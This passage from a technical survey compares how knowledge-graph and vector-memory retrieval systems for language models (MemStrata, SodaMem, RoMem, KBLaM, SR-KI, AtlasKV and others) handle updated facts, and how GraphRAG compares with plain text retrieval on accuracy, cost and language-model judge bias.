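| Overlaps enough to merge | 22 | 0.938 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 |
| Restates it | 32 | 0.800 |
| Unrelated | 22 | 0.477 |

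Even with the best threshold, a third of the pairs that the system would have treated as restatements were something else. Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair from one group scores higher than one from another, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The abstract says the two groups are contradictions and restatements, but the results section says they are restatements and all the other pairs. If the results section is right, the AUROC is weaker evidence about contradictions, because the other pairs include unrelated statements, which are easy to tell apart from restatements. This discrepancy doesn't affect the averages in the table.

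MemStrata compares subjects and relations instead of embeddings, and removes a retired fact from the search. The table shows how often the model gave the old value on each of Yadav's four sets of 20 to 30 software facts, when it had to answer every question:

| What changed | Plain text retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 35% | 0% |
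| Software versions | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 35% | 0% |

Plain text retrieval probably did better on versions because a higher number looks newer. Using a language model to judge possible contradictions worked badly. When the answering model was allowed to decline, systems with such a judge gave the old value 25% to 60% of the time, and on every set they did so more often than plain text retrieval. These were small models, so the result doesn't show that Graphiti's contradiction check would fail with a stronger one.

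MemStrata's error rate is near zero largely because it is designed to keep old values from reaching the model, which therefore can't repeat them. Recognising that a fact has changed is harder. The rule worked for about 97% of these facts, which all followed a template and had a single value. On messier sentences, the program extracted usable triples only about 44% of the time, and Yadav set that test aside as flawed. Yadav's company sells MemStrata, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment.

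The test was also unusually hard for plain text retrieval because the old and new statements differed only in the value, with no dates or words such as "former" to show which was current. In an earlier version, old statements carried the label "[OUTDATED]", and removing it lowered one baseline's accuracy by 14 points. Real documents often contain dates or similar clues, so plain text retrieval would probably make fewer stale-fact errors on them.

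### Typed links and source quotations: SodaMem

SodaMem, by Wan and colleagues, also closes an old fact when a new one replaces it, but records more about how the two are related. It uses separate types of link for a fact that supersedes, contradicts or updates another. This lets the system distinguish a change of chief executive from a disagreement between two sources about who held the job at a given time.

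The program also rejects any fact that doesn't point to words that appear verbatim in the original message. This prevents a model from storing a fact with no source, though it can still misread the words it quotes. Zep's *Context Graph overview* similarly warns that its links to episodes identify a fact's source but don't guarantee that the fact is correct.

SodaMem uses dates when it searches, but cautiously. If a user asks about something from "two months ago" that really happened three months ago, a strict date filter would remove the right fact. The program instead adds a bonus to facts that fall in the requested period:

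`score = strength of the matches + 0.3 if the date fits`

A direct keyword match adds 0.4 to a fact's score, so a fact with the wrong date can still rank first if it matches the question well. However, when the question requires current facts, the program excludes those it has marked as superseded.

In the best of three runs on LongMemEval, SodaMem answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. The median was 90.6%. It cost $1.61 per thousand questions, not counting the cost of building the memory. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered the questions and graded the answers, so an independent judge might give a different score.

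### Keeping everything and ranking it by date: RoMem

RoMem never marks a fact as ended. It stores every statement with the date it was true, if the text gives one, and the date it arrived, then tries to rank the right statement first for each question. Mem0 has moved in a similar direction, and its 2026 version adds facts without overwriting or deleting any.

The simplest way to rank facts by date is to put the newest first, but this buries old facts that are still true, such as where Reyes was born. RoMem therefore estimates how quickly each kind of relation changes. A small network reads the name of the relation and gives it a speed between 0 and 1, low for "born in" and high for "president of". Li and colleagues trained it on records of political events, by checking whether the object of a relation had changed the next time it appeared:

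`chance of change = 1 − e^(−speed × λ × time between records)`

Here λ sets the unit of time. If λ times the gap equals 1, a speed of 0.9 gives a 59% chance of change, and a speed of 0.05 gives 5%.

When a question arrives, RoMem starts with the relevance scores from HippoRAG 2's search and adjusts them:

`final score = relevance × (1 + 0.3 × fit with the date)`

To calculate the fit, it represents each entity as a set of arrows that rotate over time, at a rate that depends on the relation's speed. A fact fits best when the arrows line up, which should happen near the date when the fact was true. Lind's arrows should be closer to alignment than Reyes's for a question about today, and Reyes's should be closer for a question about 2023. Reyes's birthplace barely rotates, so the age of that fact doesn't lower its fit.

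On MultiTQ, a set of questions about dated events, RoMem raised the share of correct answers based on the five highest-ranked results from 11.2% to 36.6%. That share fell to 10.0% when every relation had the same speed. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On LoCoMo's questions about time, the search found 72.6% of the needed evidence in its top ten results, up from 64.5%, but average answer quality across the whole test did not change.

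RoMem can only reorder what the search has found, and its arrows require training on each new graph. The old fact also stays in the list, so the model may still receive it alongside the new one and make the stale-fact errors that MemStrata prevents when its rule works.

### Facts that arrive late or out of order

Updates don't always arrive in the order events happened. Suppose that in April 2026 someone adds a press release from June 2018 that says, "Ana Soto is chief executive of Orla Labs." This should add a row for Soto that ends when Reyes took over in 2019 and leave the other rows unchanged.

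MemStrata would get this wrong because it orders facts by when they arrive instead of by their real dates. It would mark the fact about Lind as outdated and make Soto the current chief executive. Yadav lists using real dates as future work.

Graphiti's result depends first on the date attached to the press release. If the operator gives only the upload date, the present-tense rule makes Soto chief executive from April 2026. With the correct date, her row starts in June 2018 and has no end, so it overlaps with Reyes's and Lind's rows. The published rule favors newly arrived information and ends a contradicted fact when the new one begins. Taken literally, it would end Reyes's and Lind's terms in 2018, before they had started. A better rule would compare the start dates and close Soto's row instead. Rasmussen and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the current software may handle it differently.

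RoMem handles late facts more easily, because it has no rows to close. It uses Soto's date to rank her below Lind for a question about today and above him for one about 2018. But this works only if the program can find a date, and many statements don't include one.

An early announcement causes a different problem. If the company says on 1 February that Lind will replace Reyes as chief executive on 1 March, Graphiti can record both the start of his term and the end of hers in advance. Her row then counts as retired from 1 February, although she keeps the job for another month. A search that hides retired rows would leave her out during that month, so a search for the current chief executive has to filter by valid time.

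A corrected date is harder to store. Suppose the company later corrects Lind's start date from 1 March to 15 February. Each Graphiti link holds only one start date, so changing it would erase the earlier one. A full bi-temporal database would keep the old row and add a new one, so an auditor could see both dates and when the system had each on record.

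## Passing facts to the model as vectors: KBLaM

KBLaM (Knowledge Base augmented Language Model) turns each triple into a pair of vectors instead of putting it in the prompt as text. It inserts these vectors into the model's attention layers, where the network combines information from different parts of its input. Every triple in the store is available for every question, so the system needs no separate search.

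### Earlier systems that used vectors

Verga, Sun and colleagues used this idea before today's large models, in *Facts as Experts* (2020). They attached a memory of 1.54 million Wikidata triples to a model that fills in missing words. Each key in the memory represented a subject and a relation, and its value was the set of matching objects. To complete "Charles Darwin was born in …", the model computed a vector for the gap, found the closest key, and used that key's objects in its prediction.

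The researchers could add new facts to this memory without further training. In one test, they removed the facts behind a set of trivia questions from both the training text and the memory, and the model answered 38.7% of the questions correctly. Restoring the facts to the memory, but not to the training text, raised this to 48.0%.

Replacing facts worked less well. When Verga and colleagues changed the stored answers to plausible alternatives, the model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions, because the changes contradicted what it had learned in training. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) later reported 46.9% accuracy on changed facts. Higher accuracy required changing the weights as well, which made the model worse at recalling unchanged facts.

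G-Retriever (2024) instead puts a vector in the prompt, where a word's embedding would normally go. It finds a small connected part of the graph that matches the question, and a graph neural network, which updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, condenses this subgraph into one vector. Researchers call this vector a soft prompt because it influences the model as a prompt does but doesn't correspond to any words. A single vector can't hold the details of many triples, so G-Retriever also writes out the subgraph as text. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) applies soft prompts to graphs with missing facts.

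### Queries, keys and values

Llama 3 8B, the model used for KBLaM, has 32 attention layers. In each one, the network computes three vectors for every token:

- The query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text.
- The key represents what kind of information the token offers.
- The value holds the information itself.

The layer compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. A closer match gives a higher score, and a higher score gives a larger weight:

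`score = (query · key) ÷ √D`

`weight = exp(score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens compared`

D is the length of the vectors. The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights. Researchers say a token "attends to" the tokens it gives weight to. In "Dana Reyes runs Orla Labs, and she was born in Lima", for example, "she" would probably attend to "Reyes".

A triple fits this structure well, because its subject and relation identify the fact, as a key does, and its object supplies the content.

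### From a triple to a knowledge token

Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, encode each triple in three steps:

1. A program writes the subject and relation as one phrase, "The chief executive of Orla Labs", and the object as another, "Dana Reyes".
2. A sentence encoder, OpenAI's ada-002, turns each phrase into an embedding of 1,536 numbers.
3. Two trained adapters, which are tables of weights, convert these embeddings into a key and a value for each attention layer.

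`key in layer l = key adapter for l × embedding of "The chief executive of Orla Labs"`

`value in layer l = value adapter for l × embedding of "Dana Reyes"`

The result is a knowledge token, which takes up as much room in the attention layers as one ordinary token, however long the original text was. The program computes the knowledge tokens in advance and stores them on disk.

### Rectangular attention

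When a question arrives, each of its tokens attends to all the triples as well as to the earlier tokens in the prompt. The output for prompt token n is:

`output(n) = [ Σₘ exp(aₙₘ) Vₘ + Σᵢ exp(bₙᵢ) vᵢ ] ÷ [ Σₘ exp(aₙₘ) + Σᵢ exp(bₙᵢ) ]`

- The sums over m cover the M triples. Vₘ is the value of triple m, and aₙₘ is the score between token n and that triple's key.
- The sums over i cover the prompt up to token n. vᵢ is the value of token i, and bₙᵢ is the ordinary attention score.

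The scores for triples use an extra set of trained queries. Without any triples, the formula becomes ordinary attention and the model behaves as it did before.

The triples don't attend to each other or to the prompt, so for M triples and a prompt of N tokens, the table of attention scores has N rows and M + N columns. This is why Wang and colleagues call the method rectangular attention. With 10,000 triples and a 20-token question, each of a layer's parallel attention heads computes about 200,000 scores. If the same triples were text in the prompt, at 20 tokens each, each head would compute about 20 billion. Doubling the number of triples roughly doubles the number of scores in KBLaM and quadruples it when the triples are text.

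The same independence makes updates simple. Each triple's vectors depend only on its own text, so when "Dana Reyes" changes to "Tomas Lind", the program computes only a new value. The key for "The chief executive of Orla Labs" stays the same. The program can also add or delete a triple without changing the others. In an ordinary prompt, changing the name would alter the vectors of all the later tokens, because the network computes them partly from the earlier ones.

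However, the program must remove the old value. If the store contains both (Orla Labs, chief executive, Dana Reyes) and (Orla Labs, chief executive, Tomas Lind), their keys are identical, so they get the same weight in every layer. The model receives an equal blend of the two names' vectors, with nothing to show which is current. Two offices of the same company would blend in the same way, even though both are correct. An operator could write a year into the key, as in "The chief executive of Orla Labs in 2023", but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

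### Keeping the triples from drowning out the question

The attention weights add up to 1, so a large number of triples can take almost all the weight away from the question. Suppose each of the question's 20 tokens scores 2 and each of 10,000 triples scores 0. The exponentials of the question's scores add up to about 148 and those of the triples' scores to 10,000, so the question gets 1.5% of the weight.

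KBLaM corrects for this when answering by adding the same amount to every triple's score:

`shift = log C − log M`

Wang and colleagues set C to 100, the largest number of triples in any training example. For 10,000 triples, this gives:

`log 100 − log 10,000 = log 0.01 ≈ −4.6`

Lowering a score by 4.6 multiplies its exponential by 0.01, so the 10,000 triples together weigh as much as 100 would without the correction. In the example, the sum of their exponentials falls from 10,000 to 100, and the question's share of the weight rises to about 60%.

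The correction lowers every triple's score equally, so it doesn't help the right triple stand out. Suppose the right triple scores 8 and the others 0. The right triple gets 97% of the weight that goes to triples when there are 100 of them, but only 23% when there are 10,000, and the rest goes to irrelevant facts. KBLaM's successors deal with this by discarding most of the triples before taking the average.

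### Training on invented facts

Wang and colleagues left Llama 3 8B's weights unchanged and trained only the adapters and the extra queries. This training was meant to teach the adapters to translate the encoder's vectors into the model's, so the particular facts didn't matter much. GPT generated about 45,000 names and gave each a description, a purpose and a set of objectives, for a total of 135,000 triples. One example is ThornTactician, a strategy game set in ancient Rome. The researchers told GPT to avoid descriptions that matched the names, so that the model couldn't guess the answers from the names.

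Each training example had 10 to 100 triples, a question and an answer. For a tenth of the questions, the triples contained no answer, and the model learned to reply that it couldn't find the information. Training took one to two days on a single GPU, and an operator doesn't have to repeat it when the facts change. The system could hold over 10,000 triples on one 80 GB GPU, although Llama 3 8B accepts only about 8,000 tokens of ordinary text.

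### Retrieval, answers and refusals

The model learned to attend to the right triple, though training did not explicitly reward it for doing so. In the middle attention layer, the right triple usually had the highest score, even in large stores. On synthetic triples held back from training, KBLaM placed the right one in the top five about as often as BM25, a standard keyword search. It did better than BM25 when a question altered the name, such as "Euler's Building" for "Euler's Edifice". The scores also give an operator some indication of which triples influenced an answer.

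On the synthetic facts, KBLaM's answers were about as good as those from a model with all the triples in its prompt, though memory limits restricted that comparison to 200 triples. KBLaM's answers were worse on triples from the emails of Enron, a former energy company, but still better than those from the model without any facts. KBLaM's retrieval also declined more than BM25's on the Enron triples. Wang and colleagues think more varied training data would help.

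The KBLaM paper tests refusals with 100 questions at a time, 20 of which have no answer in the store. As the store grew, KBLaM refused more of the questions it should have answered, and these wrong refusals rose more sharply when the triples were put in the prompt instead. Neither method became worse at refusing the questions that had no answer.

Wang and colleagues did not compare the quality of KBLaM's answers with those of a model given only the five most relevant triples. That would have been the most useful comparison, because few systems would put thousands of triples in a prompt when they could search for the relevant ones. They compared the two approaches only on time and memory. KBLaM generated text faster, and with 512 triples in its store it used about as much GPU memory as a prompt with five retrieved triples.

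The KBLaM paper also didn't test whether a stored fact overrides an older one in the model's weights, which was the weak point of *Facts as Experts*. The method needs access to the model's attention layers, so an operator can't add it to a model available only through a vendor's service.

### Why exact names and numbers can be lost

The value vector has a fixed size, and the encoder that produces it was designed to place similar meanings close together. It may keep the gist of a text but lose the exact wording. Two examples from the Enron data show the effect:

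| Subject | Stored value | KBLaM's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unocal (objectives) | "secure OPIC funds for offshore oil and natural gas projects" | "securing offshore oil and gas reserves" |
| Sitraka (description) | "a provider of Internet software technologies for IT organizations" | "a software company providing networking solutions for businesses" |

OPIC was a US government agency that financed investment abroad. The first answer described a plan to obtain OPIC funding as a plan to obtain oil and gas.

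Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable for descriptions but a problem for exact names and numbers. Many of the facts that people need to update are names or numbers, such as chief executives, prices and software versions. Yadav's comparison of contradictory statements suggests that timeouts of 1,800 and 3,600 seconds have similar embeddings, so the model may not be able to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a setting that controls how much the system compresses triples, because some triples contain more information than others.

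### SR-KI: training one layer to find the right facts

In *SR-KI*, Yu, Huang and Liu (2025) keep KBLaM's knowledge tokens but train the model directly to attend to the right ones. They first looked for the layer where correct facts matter most, by giving correct triples to one layer at a time and random triples to the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, this was layer 25.

They then added a penalty for attending to the wrong triples at that layer:

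`penalty = −log [ exp(s ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(sᵢ ÷ T) ]`

Here s is the right triple's average attention score over the prompt, and the sum covers that triple and the wrong triples with the highest scores. Setting T to 0.05 magnifies small differences between scores. The penalty is close to zero when the right triple scores well above the wrong ones.

When the model answers a question, each layer up to the 25th keeps only its 100 highest-scoring entries, and the later layers reuse the 100 from layer 25. Without this reuse, accuracy at identifying a fact's source in a store of 10,000 entries fell from 78.0% to 50.0%.

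The tests used Wikidata facts in Chinese. Each fact had a companion entry that linked it to a random letter, and the model had to give both the fact and its letter, as a simple form of source citation. The table shows how often the letter was right and what share of the needed entries ranked in the top ten at layer 25 (Recall@10):

| Entries in the store | KBLaM: letter | SR-KI: letter | KBLaM: Recall@10 | SR-KI: Recall@10 |
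|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.3% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 78.2% | 94.7% | 9.5% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 78.0% | 1.2% | 93.2% |
| 40,000 | Out of memory | 69.4% | Out of memory | 88.9% |

SR-KI held the 40,000 entries on a 40 GB GPU. These seem to include the companion entries, so they probably represent about 20,000 facts. With that many entries, SR-KI's Recall@10 was 98.6% for questions about one fact but 70.5% for questions about two different entities.

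KBLaM's drop in accuracy at 10,000 entries looks too severe to be a retrieval problem alone. Guessing a letter at random would be right about 4% of the time, so the model had probably stopped producing sensible answers. One possible cause is a missing scaling correction. Yu and colleagues' equations don't include it, and if their KBLaM runs didn't either, the model's attention would have gone mostly to the triples instead of the questions.

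Ordinary search came closer to matching SR-KI. Yu and colleagues tested a search that simply compared the question's embedding with those of the entries. On a stricter measure, which requires the needed entries to rank at the very top, this search scored 93.0% with 1,000 entries, against 94.2% for SR-KI. With 40,000 entries, it scored 71.1% against 80.3%. SR-KI's training therefore helps mainly with large stores.

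SR-KI was worse than KBLaM at refusing unanswerable questions, and both did poorly on them as the store grew. With 40,000 entries in the store, SR-KI's accuracy on the letters fell from 69.4% to 52.3% when the questions used other names for the same entities and relations.

### AtlasKV: a hierarchy of keys

The computing resources KBLaM needs grow in proportion to the number of triples, so a graph with a billion triples still requires too much. *AtlasKV* (Huang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing the question with every key by grouping the keys into three levels. A clustering program puts similar keys together, and each higher-level key is an average of the keys grouped under it.

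For a billion triples, each group has about 1,000 members, since 1,000 is the cube root of a billion. Within each attention layer, the search goes down through the levels:

1. It compares the query with the 1,000 top-level keys and keeps the best 128.
2. It compares the query with the 128,000 middle-level keys below those and keeps the best 64.
3. It compares the query with the 64,000 individual keys below those and keeps the best 16, whose values it passes to the model.

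`1,000 + 128,000 + 64,000 = 193,000 comparisons`

Only the keys needed for the current step have to be on the GPU, so AtlasKV used less than 20 GB of GPU memory with a billion triples. The rest must be stored elsewhere. With the smaller of the two main encoders tested, the key and value embeddings take about 1.5 kilobytes per triple, or 1.5 terabytes for a billion triples. Moving keys to and from the GPU also takes time. With 10,000 triples, an answer took 6.2 seconds on average with the hierarchy and 2.1 seconds without it.

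AtlasKV also uses more varied training data than KBLaM, whose synthetic facts cover only three properties. AtlasKV takes triples from a large graph extracted from Wikipedia and has a language model turn each relation into a noun. For example, "produces" becomes "product", which can form a key such as "the product of Orla Labs".

Huang and colleagues measured memory use with up to a billion triples but measured accuracy mostly with 10,000 or fewer. The table shows how often the right triple had the highest attention score among 10,000, using Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller encoder. CC and Pes2o are test sets built from graphs of web pages and scientific papers, respectively.

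| Test set | KBLaM | AtlasKV with hierarchy | AtlasKV without hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 9.1% | 21.8% | 27.3% |
| Pes2o | 0.0% | 16.4% | 47.3% |
| CC | 3.6% | 40.0% | 61.8% |

These results are stronger evidence of KBLaM's difficulties than the missing letters in SR-KI's test, because the scaling correction doesn't change the order of triples within a layer. But the results also depend on the encoder. With a larger one, KBLaM scored 20.7% on Enron, slightly ahead of AtlasKV with its hierarchy (19.0%).

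On questions whose answers were among 10,000 triples, even AtlasKV's better results averaged only 46 out of 100 on the CC set and 51 on the Pes2o set, as scored by GPT-4o. AtlasKV would probably do worse with a billion triples, since it would have many more similar keys to confuse.

### Updating the hierarchy

Huang and colleagues explain how to build the hierarchy but not how to update it. The work an update takes probably depends on the kind of change. Replacing Dana Reyes with Tomas Lind changes only a value, so the keys and groups can stay as they are. But AtlasKV can also store a triple in reverse, with the object in the key, as in "the company led by Dana Reyes", and then the same edit would change a key.

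Adding a fact means placing its key in one of the groups and adjusting the averages above it. One new key hardly moves the average of a group of 1,000, so if the new fact is unlike its neighbours, the search may discard the whole group before it reaches that fact. An operator who adds many facts would probably have to regroup the keys from time to time, much as Zep's operators have to recompute its communities.

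### Questions that need several facts

The experiments on KBLaM, SR-KI and AtlasKV did not include multi-hop questions. KBLaM and SR-KI were tested on questions about two entities, but the two facts needed to answer each question can be found independently.

The Orla Labs question is harder. "In which country was the head of Orla Labs born?" closely matches the key "The chief executive of Orla Labs" but not "The birthplace of Tomas Lind", because Lind's name isn't in the question. The model would have to either retrieve his name in one layer and use it to find his birthplace in a later one, or write down the name and attend to the triples again as it continues its answer. Wang and colleagues expect that training on step-by-step reasoning could help. Huang and colleagues write that treating triples as independent facts, as their own design does, hinders multi-hop reasoning.

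Ju, Weng and colleagues (2026) did test multi-hop questions in *Knowledge Capsules*, with a system that uses both vectors and text. It searches a graph for relevant triples, inserts their key and value vectors into the attention layers, and adds the sentences the triples came from to the prompt. The language model computes the vectors itself by reading each triple as a short sentence, so the system needs no trained adapters.

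The vectors made little difference on HotpotQA. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full system answered 33.3% of the 120 questions correctly, against 32.5% with the retrieved text alone, a gap of one answer. With Mistral-7B, the gap was three answers.

The vectors helped much more in one test on drug interactions, where the answer had to be an exact database identifier. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 33.3% when Ju and colleagues added them, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 74.3% to 75.4%. Much of Mistral's gain may come from writing identifiers in the right format, which the researchers say affected scores on this test.

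Keeping the text in the prompt gives the model the exact names and numbers that a vector may lose, but each fact is then stored twice. When Lind replaces Reyes, the operator has to update both the vectors and the source sentence, or the model will receive one name through its attention layers and the other in its prompt.

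## Graph retrieval compared with plain text retrieval on accuracy and cost

Most of the scores so far come from researchers presenting their own graph systems. Graphs usually show smaller gains in comparisons where every system uses the same documents and models. They help with some questions that require combining facts from several documents, but plain text retrieval is about as good at finding single facts and takes much less computation to set up.

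### Graphs extracted from text

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared plain text retrieval with several graph systems, using the same passage length, embedding model and answering model (Llama 3.1 8B) throughout. GPT-4o-mini extracted the graphs. (Han also led the survey of graph retrieval mentioned in the opening section.) The first two columns give F1 and the last two give accuracy:

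| System | NaturalQuestions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | NovelQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 57.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 56.5 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 53.0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 39.2 |
| Extracted triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 37.8 |

GraphRAG's local search gives the model descriptions of the entities and relations closest to the question, along with low-level summaries. Global search gives it only high-level summaries, which leave out many of the details needed to answer these questions.

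The two best graph systems gained about two to three points on the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, and lost about two to four on the single-fact questions in NaturalQuestions. Searching the extracted triples did worst, partly because extraction left about a third of the answer entities in NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA out of the graphs.

Much of GraphRAG's gain over plain text retrieval on MultiHop-RAG came from retrieving more text. With Llama 3.1 70B, GraphRAG's local search scored 71.2% and plain text retrieval 65.8%, but GraphRAG retrieved an average of 9,770 tokens per question and plain text retrieval 3,631. When Han and colleagues increased plain text retrieval to about the same amount of text as GraphRAG, it scored 71.0%. GraphRAG still did better on questions about time (49.1% against 43.7%).

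GraphRAG can regain the lead when a stronger model extracts the graph. When GPT-4o built the graph, GraphRAG scored 75.1% with the 70B model, but the better graph made no difference with the 8B model.

Each method also answers some questions that the other gets wrong. On MultiHop-RAG with the 8B model, 13.6% of the questions were answered correctly only by GraphRAG, and 11.6% only by plain text retrieval. Putting the results of both searches in the prompt raised the 70B model's accuracy by 6.4% over the better single method, but the system then has to build and search both indexes.

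### How a model judge can distort a comparison

Researchers often compare graph systems as Edge and colleagues did, by having a language model choose the better of two answers. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* by running LightRAG twice on the same questions and having GPT-4o-mini judge the two sets of answers. One set won 90% to 10%.

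The winning answers came first in the judge's prompt and were also longer. A judge can favour an answer because of where it appears (position bias) or because it is longer (length bias). Among answers of about 200 tokens, just 25 extra tokens produced a gap of more than 50 points in the win rate. Chance also affects the results. When a comparison of two closely matched systems was repeated five times, each system won at least once and one run was a tie.

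The questions themselves were often poor. Earlier tests generated them from the beginnings and ends of documents, and for a Harry Potter novel this method produced a question about predicting box office success. Zeng and colleagues instead generated questions from a graph of the text and the matching passages. They then corrected the judging in four ways:

1. The judge scores each pair of answers in both orders, and the program averages the scores.
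2. The system with the shorter answer writes it again at about the length of the longer one. The researchers discard pairs that still differ by more than ten words.
3. The whole comparison runs 25 times.
4. Equal scores count as a tie.

LightRAG's developers reported a 66.7% win rate against plain text retrieval on a collection of agriculture textbooks, but a second test on the same collection found 39.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second test used new questions and allowed ties. In that test, FastGraphRAG, which ranks what it finds with PageRank, came first, followed by Microsoft's GraphRAG, plain text retrieval and LightRAG. The top two each led plain text retrieval by less than 8 points, measured as wins minus losses. Even these leads may be overstated, since questions generated from a graph could favor graph systems.

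The leads also required much more computation. GraphRAG used about 326,000 tokens per question, FastGraphRAG 16,500 and plain text retrieval 4,200.

Newer language-model judges are less biased by the order in which they see two answers, but the order still affects their verdicts. Han and colleagues compared GraphRAG's local search with plain text retrieval on questions about meeting transcripts. With GPT-4o as judge, GraphRAG's win rate on comprehensiveness was 97% with the answers in one order and 12% with them in the other. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 44% and 12%.

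Averaging the two orders gives a fairer result. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, GraphRAG's global search won 57% of comparisons on diversity but only 3% on comprehensiveness. Edge and colleagues found that GraphRAG won easily on comprehensiveness. Both results could be right, because Edge and colleagues used questions about whole collections, while most of the questions about the meetings concerned particular people or events.

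### A 2026 test with a newer model

Reference answers avoid some of these problems. Tuora, Galiński and colleagues (2026), in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG*, used GPT-OSS-120B to build the indexes, answer the questions and check each answer's factual claims against the reference. The scores are out of 100:

| System | COVID-QA | eManual | Tech-QA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnWeaver | 38.2 | 48.1 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
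| Plain text retrieval | 37.9 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 20.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 30.9 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| No documents | 21.4 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 14.8 |

UnWeaver, the researchers' own system, extracts entities and uses them to find passages, but doesn't store relations between the entities. Its scores barely differed from those of plain text retrieval. HippoRAG 2 led by about two points on both Tech-QA and MuSiQue, the only multi-hop dataset of the four.

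GraphRAG came last among the retrieval systems on all four question sets, and on MuSiQue it did worse than the model did without any documents. These sets ask for particular facts, so they don't test GraphRAG's main purpose. Still, using it for such questions would mean paying a lot for worse answers, because indexing MuSiQue took GraphRAG 68 million language-model tokens, compared with about 5 million for HippoRAG 2. Plain text retrieval only had to compute embeddings.

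In *HVM-GraphRAG*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that graph systems did not consistently do better than BM25, a keyword search method, on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers.

### A ready-made graph: STaRK-Prime

Errors in extraction can't explain results on a graph that already exists. STaRK-Prime is a biomedical dataset with about 129,000 entities, such as drugs, genes and diseases, and 8.1 million relations. Each entity also has a text description. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, tested nine set-ups on it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The model had to answer each question and list the entities that its answer relied on:

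| What the system searches | First entity correct | Correct entity in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 61.5% | 75.2% |
| Descriptions that also list direct relations | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Ready-made graph only | 13.8% | 18.3% |
| Descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 56.0% | 69.7% |
| Descriptions and the ready-made graph | 64.2% | 78.0% |
| Descriptions, with fixed rewriting and reranking steps | 62.4% | 80.7% |
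| Descriptions, with an agent choosing among those steps | 65.1% | 81.7% |
| Descriptions, with an agent that has only a search tool | 68.8% | 84.4% |
| Descriptions and the ready-made graph, with an agent | 60.6% | 78.9% |

The agent with one search tool most often returned a correct entity in its first five results. Plain text retrieval ranked a correct entity first slightly more often, provided each description also listed the entity's direct relations. The percentages imply about 109 questions, so the two set-ups differ by one question in the second column and two in the third.

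Adding the graph's facts to the descriptions raised first-entity accuracy by eight points, while searching the graph separately helped much less. An operator with a good graph might therefore benefit from writing each entity's relations into its text and using ordinary retrieval. This approach only covers relations one link away, and when a relation changes, the operator must rewrite and re-embed the text of both entities it connects.

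The ready-made graph improved results by about three points over descriptions alone, while the extracted graph lowered them by about five. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extracted graph's lower accuracy and coverage.

Agents also use many tokens, because each step resends the whole history to the model. The agent with one tool averaged 237,000 tokens per question. Adding graph search nearly doubled this to 466,000 and lowered accuracy. A version that removed duplicates and wrote the triples more compactly used 272,000 tokens, even though it searched more of the graph. This version raised first-entity accuracy to 64.2%, still below the agent without a graph.

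### Why finding more doesn't always help

A system can retrieve the right fact without the model using it. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a wider graph search raised the share of correct entities in the prompt from 77.5% to 83.5%, but the share that the model included in its answers stayed at about 48%. When the one-tool agent searched more widely, by sending several searches at once and skipping repeated documents, it found 94.4% of the correct entities instead of 83.8%, but its first-entity accuracy fell from 68.8% to 54.1%.

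An entity's position in the prompt strongly affected whether the model used it. The model used 85.5% of the correct entities in the first tenth of the prompt, but only 26.3% of those between 30% and 40% of the way through. Newer models handle long prompts better, so this effect may now be smaller.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. One question called for "an investigational" drug that had been studied for high blood pressure. The prompt contained all 14 correct drugs, and the model named one, which is a reasonable answer to a question in the singular. The test counted the other 13 as missed.

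Graph links can also lead to text that is only loosely related to the question. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the effects of climate change that leads to passages on economic policy. In the paper's tests on medical questions from GraphRAG-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (2025), graph systems such as LightRAG and HippoRAG found somewhat more of the necessary evidence than plain text retrieval. But the text they retrieved scored 36.9% to 54.6% for relevance, compared with 62.9% for plain text retrieval.

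LinearRAG tries to keep the useful links without the irrelevant text. It connects entities to the sentences and passages that mention them, and stores no relations. A search starts with the entities in the question and spreads scores through sentences that resemble it:

`new score = max(old score, Σ [similarity of sentence × total old score of its entities])`

The sum covers every sentence that mentions the entity. In the Orla Labs example, the company starts with a score of 1. Suppose the sentence about Dana Reyes's job has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and one about a sailing race the company sponsors has 0.1. After one round, Reyes scores 0.8 and the race 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, the program drops the race and continues from Reyes. If the sentence about her birthplace, Lima, has a similarity of 0.6, Lima scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Finally, the program ranks the passages with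 Personalized PageRank, as HippoRAG 2 does.

The accuracy of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, was:

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text retrieval | 58.6% | 43.0% | 29.6% | 61.7% |
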